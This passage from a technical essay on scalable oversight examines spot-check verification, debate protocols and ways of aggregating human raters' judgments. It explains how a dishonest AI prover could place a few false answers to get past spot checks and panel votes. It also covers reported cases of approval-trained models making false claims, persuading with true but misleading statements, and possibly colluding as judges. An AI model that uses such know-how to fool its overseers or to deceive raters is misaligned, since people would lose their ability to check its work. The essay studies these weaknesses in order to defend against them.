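However, this comparison favours people. Kohli drew the ten labels for each item from the pooled answers of all annotators, so they don't represent ten actual people answering the whole set. More importantly, the human majority defined the correct answer. If most annotators misread a sentence, their answer was scored as correct, and models that read it properly were marked wrong. A large enough human panel was therefore right by definition, so the comparison could not have revealed a floor on human error even if there was one.

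Knight and Leveson's experiment checked programs against an independent standard of correctness and showed that people who work separately make the same mistakes. The programs rarely failed, though, and writing a program is quite different from judging a passage. The results support the general explanation, but a developer can't use them to estimate how large the effect would be in contract review.

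The study by Stinson and colleagues is closer, because it measures people's yes-or-no judgments against known answers. But its participants, half of whom were 25 or younger, answered trivia questions within 20 seconds from memory or guesswork. An expert reviewing a contract has the text at hand and more time. The 30 percent floor could be much too high for such experts, or too low for passages that involve a widespread legal misconception.

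For a contract, the floor depends on how many passages are like Kim's question about dislike, which most people got wrong, and how many are like the one about slow business, which most got right. A developer could estimate this by giving raters passages with known answers and counting those that most raters get wrong. With 100 such passages and a true share of 5 percent, the estimate would typically be off by about 2 percentage points. It would also tend to be too low, because the passages with known answers are those that experts could settle, which are probably easier than the rest.

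## Whether redundancy makes a whole computation robust

If a developer runs this test and finds no passage that most raters misjudge, and the raters err independently, then a large enough panel judges practically every passage correctly. This is the best a majority vote can do. Can a verifier then check the whole contract by asking the panel about 40 of its passages?

The suggestion by Chen and colleagues that redundancy could make tasks robust seems to rest on three steps:

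1. If several people answer a question and the majority decides, the verdict is stable.
2. If every verdict is stable, the computation is robust.
3. If the computation is robust, a few random spot checks are enough.

Majority votes give stable verdicts when raters err independently, and Chen and colleagues prove that spot checks are enough if a computation is robust. The weak step is inferring from stable verdicts that the whole computation is robust. The figures below are illustrative and not from their paper.

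### What redundancy does for an honest prover

An honest prover lists the settled answer to each question (the one most raters would give) and fails if a rater gives a different answer in even one spot check. If individual raters depart from the settled answer 10 percent of the time, the prover passes 40 checks with probability 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent. Having a panel decide each check by majority vote largely solves this problem.

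| Raters per check | Answers for 40 checks | Honest prover passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 120 | 32% |
| 5 | 200 | 71% |
| 7 | 280 | 90% |
| 9 | 360 | 96.5% |

A dishonest prover whose list is just over 5 percent wrong passes all 40 checks by panels of nine about 12 percent of the time, which is within the protocol's limit of 13 percent.

The verifier could instead ask one rater per check and tolerate some mismatches. An honest prover's list then differs from the raters' answers on 10 percent of checks, and a list that is 5 percent wrong differs on about 14 percent. To tell these rates apart as reliably as panels of nine do, the verifier needs about 550 checks and should reject if it finds more than 67 mismatches. This takes 190 more answers than the panels.

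The limit of 67 also works only if the verifier knows how often raters disagree with the settled answer. If they disagree 14 percent of the time instead of 10, an honest prover passes only about 12 percent of the time. With panels of nine, it would still pass 85 percent of the time.

### Why the computation stays fragile

Take a contract that passes only if every one of its m passages passes, and let an odd number k of raters judge each passage. The prover's list now has mk answers. (Because the protocol assumes one fixed answer per question, each entry has to name the rater as well as the question.)

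If all k raters agree on a passage, a prover who changes (k + 1)/2 of their answers reverses the panel's verdict, and that one verdict can reverse the output. As a fraction of the whole list, this is

((k + 1)/2) / (mk) = (1/(2m)) · (1 + 1/k)

The computation can be ε-robust only if ε is smaller than this fraction. For a contract with 1,000 passages, the protocol's 2/ε checks come to the following numbers.

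| Raters per passage | Answers on the list | Changes that reverse the output | Fraction of the list | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2 | 0.067% | 3,000 |
| 9 | 9,000 | 5 | 0.056% | 3,600 |
| 101 | 101,000 | 51 | 0.05% | 3,960 |

Adding raters makes the computation slightly less robust, because the list of answers grows about twice as fast as the number the prover must change. The fraction the prover must change stays near 1/(2m) however large the panels are. With nine raters, 3,600 checks are fewer than the 9,000 answers on the list, but far more than the 1,000 needed to ask every question once.

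These figures are also too favourable, because real panels are not always unanimous. If raters err 10 percent of the time, about 7 of the 1,000 panels will reach the right verdict by five votes to four, and changing one answer reverses any of these verdicts. To get a sound contract rejected, a prover can choose among these panels. Getting a contract with one bad passage accepted is harder, because the prover has to overturn the panel on that passage, which usually takes four or five changes. An honest prover can't predict which raters will slip, so it would almost never pass 3,600 checks of individual answers.

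The verifier could avoid this by treating each panel as a single oracle that returns the majority's verdict. The list then has 1,000 stable entries, but changing one of them still reverses the output. The protocol would need 2,000 checks by panels of nine, or 18,000 answers, twice as many as it would take to put every question to its panel once.

A panel makes it unlikely that chance will change a verdict, whereas robustness limits what a prover can achieve by choosing which verdict to misreport. If the prover misreports one verdict out of 1,000, 40 checks miss it 96 percent of the time, even if raters never make random errors.

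The impossibility result by Barbara and colleagues also involves perfectly stable answers, because a random oracle always gives the same reply to the same question. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) illustrates the computation behind that result with candidate drugs. Each molecule qualifies only if it passes every one of a series of tests. The same rule applies to a contract if every passage has to pass.

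### When only a few answers are decisive

Redundancy can make a computation robust if it is concentrated on a few pivotal questions. The review in the earlier example first asks whether the buyer is a consumer and then asks 9,999 questions that depend on the answer. Suppose the computation asks the first question 1,111 times and takes the majority answer. To reverse that majority, a prover would have to change 556 answers, just over 5 percent of all 11,110. The computation is then 0.05-robust, provided that the later answers can tolerate as many errors.

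The prover can predict the extra answers without using any human time, and on average four of the 40 checks will fall on the pivotal question. But if the verifier knows which question is pivotal, it is simpler to put that question to a panel of nine every time and spot-check the rest.

Repetition also stops working when there are many decisive questions, as in the contract, where every passage is decisive. If there are p decisive questions, the copies of at least one of them make up no more than 1/p of the list, and changing about half of those copies reverses the output. Changing about 1/(2p) of all the answers is therefore always enough, which is about 5 percent for ten decisive questions.

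Cryptographic signatures offer another way to handle such computations. In Goldwasser and Kalai's *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), the oracle signs each answer together with its question. The prover then gives a short proof that it used only signed answers, so the verifier doesn't have to ask the oracle anything, even if a single answer determines the output. Chiesa and colleagues suggest that a person serving as the oracle would sign their judgments.

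Requiring raters to sign their answers protects a fragile computation against invented answers, but it wouldn't save the developer any human work the first time. Each answer needs a rater's signature, so the model can no longer rely on predicting what raters would say, and people have to judge all 1,000 passages. Signatures are more useful when several auditors want to check the same review later. A signature proves only who gave an answer, so a signed answer can still be wrong.

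### Margins across questions

A threshold rule does better than the rule that every passage must pass. Suppose a contract needs 800 of its 1,000 passages to pass, and only 700 do. A prover has to misreport 100 verdicts, or 10 percent, to get the contract accepted, so 20 panel checks are enough. This *margin* of 100 verdicts depends on the rule and the contract, not on the size of the panels.

A rule that sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects cannot have a margin everywhere. If someone starts with answers that lead to acceptance and changes them one at a time until they lead to rejection, some single change must reverse the output. For the threshold rule, this happens between 799 and 800 approved passages.

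The verifier therefore has to exclude contracts near the threshold, which it can do by demanding a stronger claim. If the prover has to list at least 850 approved passages, it needs more than 50 false entries to pass off a contract with fewer than 800. Forty checks will catch at least one false entry about 88 percent of the time. However, the verifier will also reject contracts with 800 to 849 approved passages, which meet the original standard. That standard is also strange for contracts, since one with 150 bad clauses could pass. A developer who changes the rule to make it easier to check may end up checking something less useful.

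Redundancy does help preserve a margin. Random errors pull the number of approvals towards half the total, and panels undo most of this effect. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 passages deserve approval, and single raters err 10 percent of the time on good and bad passages alike. They will approve about 820 on average, so a prover who wants the contract rejected has to misreport only about 21 verdicts. Panels of nine approve about 899, so the prover has to misreport about 100.

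Recent work has also relaxed the requirement that a computation be robust on every input. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) requires robustness only on the input the verifier is checking. Goldwasser and Kalai relax the requirement further by considering only false claims of acceptance. If the computation should reject an input, it must be impossible for a prover to make it accept without getting at least a fraction ε of the answers wrong. The verifier doesn't have to determine whether this condition holds, but the guarantee applies only if it does.

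Under this definition, even the rule that every passage must pass is robust for some contracts. If 50 of the 1,000 passages are bad, a prover who claims that all of them pass has to misreport 50 verdicts, and 40 checks will probably catch at least one. But a contract with only one bad passage will probably get through. A developer who mainly fears careless drafting might accept this, but one who fears a single planted clause should not.

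Goldwasser and Kalai also show that intermediate results can be fragile even when the final output is robust. Their method lets a prover update a short proof as a long computation proceeds. If the prover reports a running count of 612 approved passages, one changed verdict makes the count wrong, even if the contract is far from the threshold.

They also prove that, with a simple majority over many answers, a verifier with a fixed, public method, short public parameters and few questions can't be secure, because a prover can work out which answers the verifier will check. Their own scheme therefore uses a secret key to hide which answers will be checked.

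### A test with handwritten digits

The contract's formula gives a much better result when there is only one question (m = 1). Reversing the output then requires changing about half of a unanimous panel's answers, so a single large vote can be very robust.

Guan and colleagues tested a computation of this kind. Their oracle was a small image classifier that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit and recognised the digit 59.4 percent of the time. The computation queried it on many random sets of six pixels from the same image, each time about whether the image showed, say, a 5, and took the majority answer. This resembles asking one question in many phrasings, since each set of pixels gives the classifier a different view of the same digit.

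They ran their protocol on 50 images, with between 256 and about 67 million views of each. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32 for every number of views, which implies that about 80 percent of the views favoured the correct digit on a typical image. The verifier made a median of 74 to 80 checks, even with the largest number of views, to keep a false claim's chance of success below one in a trillion. At the 13 percent error rate of the earlier examples, seven checks would have been enough.

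The protocol relies on the verifier's control over the prover's machine. Before asking for an entry, the verifier restores the AI model to a saved state, so the model can't adapt its answer to earlier questions. This reset replaces the hash function in Chen and colleagues' protocol. It fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

These images are robust partly because of how they were selected. Guan and colleagues used the first 50 images on which the vote among 256 views was correct and had a robustness of at least one eighth, which excluded close votes. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show that arbitrary images or more complex computations would qualify. They also point out that a verifier could estimate a plain majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does more with the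 answers, such as using them to choose later questions, but their test circuits didn't do this.

### Random faults in von Neumann's circuits

Engineers faced a similar problem with unreliable hardware. John von Neumann treated error as "an essential part of the process" in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), and asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. Lyons names von Neumann as the source of the familiar scheme of triplicating a calculation and taking a vote.

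The circuit that takes the vote can fail as well, and errors can build up over a long computation. Von Neumann therefore replaced every wire with a bundle that should all carry the same signal. Between steps, a restoring unit takes many random groups of three wires from the bundle and passes on each group's majority signal. If 10 percent of the wires are wrong and each voting component fails once in 200 uses, one round lowers the share of wrong wires to about 3.3 percent. A second round lowers it to 0.8 percent and a third to 0.5 percent, where it stays however long the computation runs.

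As Gacs explains in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, a circuit of N reliable parts needs on the order of N log N unreliable ones. The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the panel sizes for a contract, since a longer computation has more places where a majority could be wrong. But with groups of three, restoring stops working if each voting component fails more than one time in six. According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required more reliable neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

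This construction comes close to what Chen and colleagues seem to have in mind, but it protects only against random faults. If each wire in 1,000 bundles of nine is wrong 0.5 percent of the time, an average of 45 of the 9,000 wires are wrong, but the chance that any bundle has a wrong majority is less than one in two million. An adversary who can choose which wires to corrupt needs only five, all in the same bundle. Von Neumann's method can therefore keep an honest prover's long computation reliable when raters make random mistakes, but a dishonest prover will put its few false answers where they do the most damage.

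### What remains open

Chen and colleagues list a theoretical model of redundancy among their open problems. Such a model would have to describe both how raters produce each verdict and how the verdicts combine into an output, because two computations with equally stable verdicts can differ greatly in robustness. The follow-up protocols by Guan and colleagues and by Goldwasser and Kalai don't supply this model, because they start from computations that are already robust.

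It is also still unclear which realistic tasks are robust, and one of Guan and colleagues' motivating examples suggests that the answer may vary within a single task. They imagine an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records, then reports which laws on a list the company has broken. Under their definition, the computation is robust only if changing a small fraction of the answers leaves the finding for every law the same. The finding could stay the same for a violation that shows up in hundreds of invoices. But if the only evidence of price-fixing is one email, a single misreported answer about that email changes the report, no matter how many people would have agreed on what the email meant.

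A developer could start with reviews in which people have already answered every question, and work out how many verdicts would have to change to reverse each result. This is easy when the rule counts approvals, as in the digit experiment, where Guan and colleagues calculated every circuit's robustness exactly. It is much harder when each answer determines the next question.

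## When the questions are chosen by the system under review

Past reviews show how people judged the questions they happened to get, but an AI system can change which questions they get next. If it drafts a contract, its draft determines which clauses the raters read, and in a debate, it selects which points to argue. Raters who rarely made mistakes in past reviews may then make them often.

Suppose an AI system drafts an employment contract without any protection against arbitrary dismissal, and adds a note falsely claiming that the law already forbids employers to fire people out of dislike. Most of the people Kim surveyed believed this claim, so a panel of nine drawn from them would almost never catch the error. If questions about unfair motives make up 1 percent of ordinary reviews, they hardly affect the average error rate, but a single such note could still get a bad contract approved.

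### How approval selects for shared mistakes

This can happen without the system intending it, because a developer who trains it towards whatever raters approve of also rewards the faults they miss. Suppose raters catch an ordinary fault 90 percent of the time, but a fault that fits a common misconception only 10 percent of the time. The table shows how many of 100 faulty clauses a single rater and a panel of nine would approve.

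| Faulty clauses | Approved by one rater | Approved by a panel of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 98 ordinary, 2 that fit the misconception | 11.6 | 2.1 |
| 50 ordinary, 50 that fit the misconception | 50 | 50 |
| All 100 fit the misconception | 90 | 99.9 |

In the first row, the panel approves far fewer faulty clauses than the single rater, but 96 percent of the faulty clauses it approves fit the misconception, compared with 16 percent for the single rater. Further training would favour clauses that fit the misconception and move the mix of clauses towards the one in the bottom row, where the panel does worse than one rater. The limit of large panels still applies, but the share of questions that most people get wrong is no longer fixed.

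*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a 2017 case in which researchers trained a robot to grasp an object by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. The camera showed only one angle, and the robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. More raters would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same view. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

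### What models learn from approval

More recently, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured in *Machine Bullshit* how training for approval affects what language models say. They tested two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for such training. The models acted as shop assistants who could see product details, while customers could see only the price.

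When Llama-3-8b, one of the models, had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, 12 percent of its responses claimed that the product had it before the training and 68 percent did afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the share of responses making this claim rose from 21 to 85 percent. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent. Liang and colleagues estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They concluded that it had lost its commitment to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about it.

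A hundred customers who see only the price can't detect this any better than one can. Asking people directly whether a response is misleading may not help much either. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants, Liang and colleagues found that people's agreement on whether responses contained vague, empty or misleading language was only slightly above chance, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

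In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured changes in the opinions of 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, this second model picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. With openly available models, this selection shifted opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The newer of two GPT-4o versions was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

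Falsehood itself did not seem to make claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims mattered more, and the falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many. If most raters are impressed by a large amount of apparent evidence, a majority vote won't correct for it. However, the experiments dealt with political opinions, so they don't show how often raters would approve a wrong answer.

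A model may also invent more when its audience is harder to convince. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small models for changing the beliefs of other participants in a game, who were apparently simulated. With a stubborn audience, one model's average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 during training. On one test set, invented claims rose from about one to more than six per game. By the end of training, the model's rate of using false information was nearly 1.0 with the stubborn audience and 0.73 with a neutral one. If real raters have the same effect, stricter raters alone won't solve the problem.

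### Misleading people with true statements

Checking every statement would catch invented evidence, but a system can also mislead people with statements that are true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

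Standard GPT-4o, when instructed to argue for the theory, raised people's belief in it by 11.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When it was also told to use only accurate arguments, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, but belief still rose by 4.6 points. Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief rose by 5.1 points.

The instruction worked partly because the model refused to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of conversations, and belief fell in those. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64 percent of the original. Costello and colleagues call the technique *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A speaker can do this by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing two facts side by side so that they seem connected.

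They distinguish the *local* truth of each statement from the *global* truth of the conclusion. Spot checks test only local truth. Forty panels could each correctly confirm a true statement in an argument for a false conclusion. To prevent this, the computation would also have to include the question of whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence, including evidence the system left out. That question is much harder for raters to answer.

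A rebuttal can help. After the standard model had argued for a theory, a second AI conversation corrected its false claims, and participants' belief in the theory fell below its starting level. This is encouraging for debate, where an opponent can supply missing context. But the participants also learned that the first model had misled them, which a judge in a real debate wouldn't know.

Developers' choices matter too. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were allowed to invent evidence and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2, given the same instructions, mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

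A system that controls the wording has even more freedom, since Tversky and Kahneman found that framing alone can reverse a majority's choice. Raters can also reach a correct verdict and still be left with a misleading impression. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a prover debating whether a bridge is unsafe can correctly show that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge never assesses that suggestion but may come away believing it.

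In their mathematical model, a prover signals through small shifts in its stated probabilities. They propose letting the opponent challenge the average shift over the last W rounds. A prover whose shift is at least 1/(d√W) then wins at most once in 150 debates, where d is the precision setting of the debate protocol. The original protocol is barely affected by shifts below 1/(16d), and the new guarantee covers some of these only when W exceeds 256. The check doesn't address a prover that reports every probability accurately but chooses which true facts to mention.

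### A rule for errors in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of both debate papers, proposed a defence in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, his 2025 post for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He assumed that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Formally, if μ is a probability distribution over questions, then

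P(the human oracle is wrong on x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

In the debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also gets a *classifier* R, a rule that marks each possible question with 1 or 0. Whenever the debate reaches a question marked 1, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. The marked questions may have a total probability of at most ε under μ:

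P(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Suppose the assumption is true and Alice makes a false claim that depends on human mistakes. Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and replace their answers with correct ones. If the debate would reach the right result with an error-free oracle, Alice loses.

Bob can also mark questions that people get right and replace their answers with wrong ones, and the judge can't tell the difference. So Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such change to a fraction ε of the answers, much as an ε-robust computation does. Irving says that she wins if and only if such an argument exists, provided both debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Bob can mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. Irving expected the rule to still achieve something in that case, but he wasn't confident.

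The rule makes Alice look for an argument that doesn't depend on a question people misjudge. Unlike self-correction, it doesn't produce the right answer to that question.

### Natural and induced distributions

The rule depends on the distribution of questions, μ. Irving distinguishes a *natural distribution*, such as the questions people normally receive, from the *induced distribution* of questions that skilled debaters put to them. Debaters could concentrate on strange questions that people rarely receive, so a low error rate on the natural distribution doesn't make the debate safe.

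For example, let ε be 1 percent. Suppose questions about motives for dismissal make up 0.5 percent of the questions people normally answer, but 80 percent of those in debates about employment contracts. If people get half of them wrong, these questions add only 0.25 percentage points to the natural error rate, but 40 points to the error rate in the debates.

If the rule uses the natural distribution, Bob may overwrite every answer about motives. He can correct all the mistakes, but he can also remove four fifths of the answers Alice might rely on, including correct ones, which can stop her from winning with a true claim. If the rule uses the induced distribution, he can overwrite only 1 percent of the answers in the debates. At least 39 percent of the answers then remain wrong, which can let Alice win with a false claim.

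A developer can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters, but may not know the natural distribution. The human error rate is still an assumption under either distribution. Training the debaters further can change the induced distribution, so an error rate measured earlier may be out of date.

### A saved copy of the debater

Bob can't write down a mark for every possible question, because there are far too many. Irving therefore uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the classifier:

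1. The debaters receive the question they will argue about.
2. The developer saves a copy of Bob's current state. This copy is Cliff.
3. The developer draws questions from μ and asks Cliff whether to reject each one, to check that he doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. If they reach a question that Cliff rejects, Bob may overwrite the human answer.

The developer resets Cliff to his saved state before every query, so he can't adjust his answers as the debate develops. Both debaters can predict what he will do, which lets Alice avoid arguments that rely on questions he would reject.

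The third step requires no human judgment. With 10,000 sampled questions and a true rejection rate of 1 percent, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points. The weakness is that Cliff has to work out where people go wrong before the debate has shown which questions matter. Irving considered building Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but didn't know how to divide the allowance of rejections when different parts of a debate can lead to the same questions.

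### Objections to the rule

A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Someone replied by suggesting paying for better answers on a sample, for example from larger teams with more expertise and time. If such a team checked 300 random questions from μ and found no mistakes, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 percent. This check would work for the mistake about dismissal, which employment lawyers would recognise. It would miss any mistake the experts share, and it requires knowing μ, which the person who suggested it admits is hard.

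Another suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it a little. Its proposer conceded that this "isn't amazing". The method shows how much error the task can tolerate, but the rule's safety depends on how often people are wrong. If the task tolerates 0.5 percent error and people are wrong 3 percent of the time, the debate may be useful but unsafe.

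A second objection concerns arguments that depend on a few decisive questions. The commenter imagined replacing the human with a *halting oracle*, a black box that always answers correctly whether a given program will eventually stop. Alice claims that a particular program stops, but can't prove it without the oracle. The answers she needs concern a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob may overwrite all of them, and Alice loses even though the oracle made no mistakes.

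This assumes that Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the question, which he does in Irving's procedure. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the contract. If μ gives each of the 400 passages equal weight and ε is 1 percent, Bob may overwrite four verdicts. Changing one is enough to make a sound contract fail, so Alice can prove that a contract is sound only if ε is below 0.25 percent.

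A developer could make Bob commit to a classifier before he sees the question. Bob could then no longer aim at one program or contract. An ideal classifier would still cover people's real mistakes, because those don't depend on what the debaters are arguing about. But Cliff would have to anticipate human error on every subject.

### What the safety case assumes

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), also at UK AISI, considered an AI system that does research inside an AI company and learns through debate to give correct answers. One of their main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges actually receive.

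Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so the assumption is about systematic error. Because a model simulates the human judges, people must not be systematically wrong too often, and the model must not systematically misrepresent their judgments too often. A model might misrepresent them deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the system it judges. Buhl and colleagues hope that tests could show a judge model to be incapable of this, but they aren't sure that this argument would work for very capable judges.

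To limit human error, they restrict the system to questions about AI research and exclude value judgments. They would test people in trial debates, using fields such as mathematics where the answers are known. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other fields, that people may have unidentified biases, and that it is unclear how small the systematic error must be. They also suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased, and cite Irving's post.

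They can't tell where human judgment fails, so they treat every remaining error as if the system had chosen it to do the most damage. Their argument works only if serious harm would take more bad actions than the error rate allows. For example, if the system takes 1,000 actions and 1 percent may be bad, sabotage would have to require well over ten bad actions.

For important output, such as a finished research paper, Buhl and colleagues would hold several debates and use the paper only if it passes all of them. This helps if the debates fail independently, but a paper with a mistake that people generally miss could pass every time. They also worry about statements that are misleading without being technically false, and would regularly reset the system so that the effects of such statements can't build up over a long period.

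They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and they don't think current techniques support a strong argument overall. They also suggest that people may make fewer errors where errors would do more harm. That is plausible for questions that arise naturally, but a system that benefits from serious errors has an incentive to look for the questions where people still make them.

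## Alternatives to a simple majority

A majority vote counts every rater equally and uses only the votes. If most raters share a mistake, the few who know better lose the vote, even if there were signs that they were right. Other methods look for such signs in raters' past answers, in their expectations about one another, or in the size of the split.

### Weights based on agreement

When raters err independently, the best rule gives more weight to better raters. A rater who is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), and the answer with the larger total weight wins. Bradley and Thompson (2011) cite this standard result in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*.

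Suppose five raters judge independently, and one is right 90 percent of the time and the other four 70 percent. If each vote is weighted by the log odds that the rater is right, the best rater's vote has a weight of 2.20 and each of the others has 0.85, so the four can outvote the best rater only if they all agree. The weighted vote is right 91.7 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the best rater alone and 89 percent for a simple majority.

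A developer rarely knows how good each rater is. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate it without any known answers. They were concerned with errors in patient records, but the method works for any set of questions that several raters have answered:

1. Guess the correct answer to each question, usually by taking the majority's answer.
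2. Treat these guesses as correct and count each rater's errors.
3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities in place of the first guesses, until the results stop changing.

Step 2 produces an *error matrix* for each rater, which records how often the rater gives each possible answer for each correct answer. A strict rater may reject many sound clauses but rarely approve a faulty one. The method then gives little weight to this rater's rejections and a lot to their approvals.

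In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) write the probability of all the observed ratings as

P(ratings) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here πₖ is the share of questions whose correct answer is k, yᵢⱼ is rater j's answer to question i, and θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) is the probability that rater j gives this answer when k is correct. Multiplying the raters' probabilities in the last product is valid only if raters err independently once the correct answer is fixed, and a shared misconception violates that condition.

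Suppose five raters judge 100 passages. Three of them share a misconception that makes them wrong on 20 passages, and two specialists get all 20 right. On the other 80 passages, everyone errs independently 5 percent of the time. The majority is wrong on the 20 misleading passages, so step 2 counts the specialists' correct answers as errors:

| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated in the first round |
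|---|---|---|
| Each rater with the misconception | 76% | 96% |
| Each specialist | 96% | 76% |

With these estimates, the three raters outweigh the specialists on the misleading passages by 9.5 to 2.3, so the next round makes the wrong answers look more certain. A different first guess would not solve the problem, because the model treats every coincidence of errors as unlikely, and under that assumption three raters are less likely than two to have been wrong together 20 times.

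McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, criticise a wider group of statistical models for still depending on the consensus. They quote a defence of one such model on the grounds that people who are close to the crowd's answer are more expert. That holds if the crowd agrees because it has good information. Dawid and Skene's method is therefore useful against careless or unusually strict raters, but it can make a shared error worse.

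### Test questions with known answers

A developer can avoid this circularity by mixing in questions with known answers and scoring raters on those. In the example, a test with the same share of misleading passages would give the specialists a combined weight of 6.4, against 3.5 for the other three, so the specialists would win on the passages where the majority is wrong.

But the test has to include the kind of question that misleads people. If it contained only ordinary passages, all five raters would score about 95 percent and get equal weights, and the specialists would still lose three to two. Similarly, most people in Kim's surveys could have passed a test about dismissals when business is slow, but most would still have been wrong about dismissals out of dislike.

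Random test questions often miss rare misconceptions. If 1 percent of questions involve a particular misconception, a test of 20 questions has an 82 percent chance of including none of them. An AI system that drafts the contract could also move its faults to subjects the test doesn't cover. And because experts have to supply the correct answers, the test can't reveal mistakes they share.

### The surprisingly popular answer

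Using raters' confidence can improve on a plain vote, as averaging their stated probabilities did in the study by Stinson and colleagues. But people who are wrong may be just as confident as those who are right. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) therefore have each rater answer the question and, instead of stating their confidence, predict what share of the others will give each answer. They then select the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than raters predicted on average.

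The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this tend to expect that others don't.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the method with a simple model. Two thirds of people say yes, although the correct answer is no. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 out of 21 would say yes. People know both figures but not which situation they are in. Someone who votes yes is two thirds sure of it, and so predicts a yes share of

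2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7

or about 86 percent. Someone who votes no is five sixths sure of that, and predicts 5/7, or about 71 percent. The average prediction is 81 percent, but only 67 percent vote yes. "No" gets 33 percent when raters expected 19, so it wins.

They compare this with the question whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, the votes and the confidence are exactly the same for both questions, and only the predictions differ:

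| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

No method that uses only votes and confidence could get both questions right, because it would see the same data twice.

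The proof that the method works for yes-or-no questions requires a very large number of raters, at least some of whom vote for the wrong answer. The raters must also share the same background knowledge, know how people would vote if either answer were true, and reason correctly from their evidence. Under these conditions, the correct answer gets more votes than it would if it were wrong. Raters who are unsure predict a number of votes between these two levels, so on average they underestimate the correct answer's support.

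Real raters may not meet these conditions perfectly. Prelec and colleagues note that people who find the prediction hard may just say 50 percent, which moves the result towards the majority answer. Raters could also cheat by predicting low support for the answer they favour, so the researchers suggest rewarding accurate predictions. If the available evidence is misleading, the method will probably return the wrong answer.

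The method could in principle correct the misconception about dismissal out of dislike. Suppose the 90 percent of people who hold it expected 95 percent of others to agree, and those who knew the law expected 80 percent to get it wrong. The average prediction would be 93.5 percent, and the correct answer would win because the wrong one received fewer votes than predicted. But if the mistaken group expected only 88 percent to agree, the average would fall to 87.2 percent, below the actual vote, and the wrong answer would win. Even in the favourable case, it would take about 300 raters to make the gap of 3.5 points twice as large as the typical chance variation in the vote.

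### How well it has worked

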